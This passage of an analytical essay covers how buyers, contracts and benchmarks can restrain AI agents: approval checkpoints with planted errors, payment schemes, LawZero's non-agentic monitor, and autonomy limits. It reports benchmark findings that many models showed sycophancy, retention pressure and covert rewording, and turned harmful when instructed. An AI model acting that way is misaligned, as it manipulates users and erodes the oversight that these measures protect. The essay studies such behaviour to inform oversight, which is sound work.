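Officers who approve drafts out of habit can undo much of the benefit. If 2% of 2,000 monthly drafts contain a serious error, 40 are bad. Attentive officers who catch 90% of them let 4 through. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, or 10 bad drafts, but the officers relax and catch only half. Then 5 get through, and claimants are slightly worse off than before.

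IMDA suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean that officers are approving drafts without checking them, or that the drafts are good. The office could tell which by planting a few drafts with known errors each month and having the system block them from being sent. If officers approve the planted drafts, the checkpoint isn't working.

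Memory is off by default, so each letter starts from the claim record. This prevents the seller from accumulating private context that makes the office reluctant to leave. Officers may have to repeat preferences, such as never opening a letter with "Unfortunately", but a style guide that the office owns would preserve most of these and would be easy to take to a rival seller. The term fails if the contract defines "memory" narrowly and the seller keeps the same information in its logs. The office needs logs for audits, so the contract should specify who can read them, for what purpose and for how long.

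Finally, the office pays for letters that officers accept, not for computing. Suppose a pipeline draft costs the seller 5 cents to compute and an agent's draft costs 40 cents. The table compares the seller's profit when it charges for computing at a 50% markup with its profit when it receives 40 cents per accepted letter.

| Draft | Share accepted | Profit per draft, charging for computing | Profit per draft, charging by accepted letter |
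|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, pipeline | 90% | 2.5 cents | 31 cents |
| Routine, agent | 94% | 20 cents | −2.4 cents |
| Difficult, pipeline | 40% | 2.5 cents | 11 cents |
| Difficult, agent | 85% | 20 cents | −6 cents |

Charging for computing encourages the seller to use the agent even for routine letters, which it barely improves. Paying per accepted letter favours the pipeline instead, but the seller would then use it for difficult letters too, and officers would have to rewrite 60 of every 100 of those. Paying $1 for each accepted difficult letter fixes this, because the seller then earns 45 cents per draft from the agent and 35 cents from the pipeline. The office has to define "difficult" by a rule in advance, or the seller will classify routine letters as difficult.

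This payment also lets the seller profit when the office approves drafts out of habit, since the fee is the same however carefully the office reads them. The seller might therefore add a button that approves fifty drafts at once. The contract could forbid bulk approval and let the office reclaim the fee if it has to correct a letter within 60 days.

Many buyers lack the bargaining power to get all this. A large software company may offer a small office only its standard terms. Small offices could buy together, as public bodies often do, or choose a smaller seller. A weak buyer can also enforce some limits without the seller's consent, such as by giving the system a read-only database account, planting test errors or keeping its own style guide, but it can't change the price structure alone.

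Large buyers also use their own controls. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, by default confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's system. Vendors can still sell their agents, but the agents can't access the rest of the company's systems without MSD's permission.

### Companies that hold back by choice

Some companies limit their products even when no buyer or law requires it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should not flatter people or try to maximise engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for a piece of code and has no wish to learn how to write it.

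Anthropic uses its constitution in training, so the document may affect Claude's behaviour more directly than a policy on a website. But like OpenAI's Model Spec, it describes how the model should act, not how the company should set prices or choose defaults. A model that politely lets users leave can still run in a product that earns more from longer agent runs. Anthropic changed one commercial incentive in February 2026 when it promised to keep Claude free of advertising, partly because ads would give the company a reason to increase the time people spend with Claude.

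LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is trying to build capable AI that isn't an agent. Its proposed "Scientist AI" has two parts. One develops theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. The system would have no goals of its own in the world and would not act on its answers.

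The proposal revives Karnofsky's case for tools, with more attention to how training can produce hidden goals. Bengio and his co-authors also suggest using a non-agentic system to check other companies' agents, blocking any action it estimates is too likely to cause harm. As a product, though, the system would face Gwern's objection that people want tasks done, not just answers. LawZero relies on philanthropy, so its existence is weak evidence about whether customers would pay for such a system.

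Ordinary software companies have taken smaller steps. In January 2026, DuckDuckGo introduced a version of its search page with AI features turned off. In February, Mozilla added a single switch to Firefox that blocks the browser's generative AI features, and said the setting would persist through updates. Both companies also offer AI, so they can compare how many people choose each version. The companion app Flourish is similarly restrained.

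### Scoring manipulative design

Buyers and journalists can reward restraint only if they can see it, and benchmarks may help. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, with language models judging the replies. One category, user retention, covers attempts to foster a feeling of friendship with the user. Others include sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, and changing the meaning of a text while claiming only to rephrase it.

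DarkBench tested 14 models from five companies and found manipulative design patterns in 48% of cases on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. The models are now old, but the companies were building similar products at the time, so the wide range suggests that developers' choices make a difference.

*HumaneBench*, which the group Building Humane Technology published in November 2025, also tests each model under its ordinary settings, with instructions to put the user's wellbeing first, and with instructions to disregard it. Most models turned harmful under the last instructions. An app's developer writes its instructions, so a good score for the underlying model doesn't guarantee that the app will behave well.

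Both benchmarks score replies, so they miss much of what makes a product hard to leave, such as nightly notifications or a year of memories that can't be moved to a rival. A company can also train its model to pass a published test. A new audit of the finished product would be more useful to a buyer. A school buying a tutoring chatbot could send it 200 goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps, and refuse to pay until its replies no longer pressure pupils to stay.

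### Whether customers reward restraint

The evidence is limited. When DuckDuckGo invited people to vote for or against AI in search, about nine in ten of more than 175,000 votes were against. But the voters chose to take part in a poll run by a company known for protecting privacy, and they did not have to give anything up to vote.

In experiments by Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024), people read product descriptions that differed only in whether they mentioned artificial intelligence. Those who saw the term were less willing to buy, especially when the product was risky, and lower emotional trust helped explain the difference. In the business market, by contrast, vendors rename ordinary software as agents because they expect the label to sell. Consumers may be warier than companies, or attitudes may have changed since 2024. The experiments varied only the wording of the descriptions, not how much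 autonomy the products had.

Anthropic's promise not to carry ads offers some evidence from the market. The company promoted the promise during the Super Bowl in February 2026, and CNBC reported the bank BNP Paribas's estimate that Claude's daily users rose 11% afterwards, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT. But any Super Bowl commercial brings attention, and Anthropic had released a new model three days before. A lasting effect on subscriptions would be better evidence.

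Customers have also rejected restraint. Some ChatGPT users objected when GPT-5 flattered them less, and experienced Claude Code users often turn off approvals that were on by default. Restraint seems easiest to sell when it removes an annoyance the customer has already noticed, such as an ad or an unwanted button. A product that is slightly less pleasant today but may be better for the user in a year is much harder to sell.

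### Stopping short of full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that no developer should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints that people have set. They favour semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

They reach this position by asking how each value that sellers and researchers invoke for agents fares as autonomy increases. They argue that risks to safety, security and privacy grow because each added freedom creates more opportunities for errors and attacks. For example, an agent that can make payments from a bank account can also empty it. Mistakes also compound over many steps, and people come to trust a system that is usually right, so they trust it even when it is wrong.

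One argument for letting a person refuse comes from a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found that nothing was coming. The example supports keeping people in control where an error would be catastrophic and irreversible, but it has much less bearing on whether software should reset a password unattended.

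Mitchell and colleagues also concede that more autonomy can make a system more helpful, efficient and relevant to its user. Critics of strict limits argue that giving up these benefits is a harm. A claimant may run short of money, for example, if a letter arrives a week late because nobody was free to approve it. People who check an agent's work also make mistakes, and IMDA accepts that people can't continuously supervise every agent at scale.

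In one of IMDA's cases, Dayos, a company that sells automation software, replaced its own helpdesk system with an agent. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. It doesn't handle the riskiest 10%, which include security changes. Dayos says retiring the old system saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The company was describing its own product, though, and a cheaper conventional helpdesk might have saved some of those fees. Even so, most employees who forget a password would probably prefer not to wait for an engineer.

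This case supports more autonomy than a rule requiring human approval for everything would allow, but it doesn't support full autonomy as Mitchell and colleagues define it. Dayos limited which requests the agent could handle and has a reviewer check a sample every two weeks. Many coding agents write and run code all day but also fall short of that definition, because their environment restricts what the code can reach. Critics would need to show a benefit that requires a system to go beyond such limits. Supporters of full autonomy hope for bigger benefits, such as help with climate change or hunger, but a system could contribute to either while people kept the power to stop it.

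The reply is stronger against limits that stay fixed as models improve. A checkpoint that caught many errors in 2025 may catch almost none now and still take an hour a day. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing autonomy in stages and reducing it again after failures. The benefits office could write that into its contract. If officers had to correct fewer than one in 1,000 acknowledgement letters over six months, the system could start sending those letters by itself, and officers would resume approving them if the correction rate doubled. An officer would still have to approve letters that stop someone's payments.
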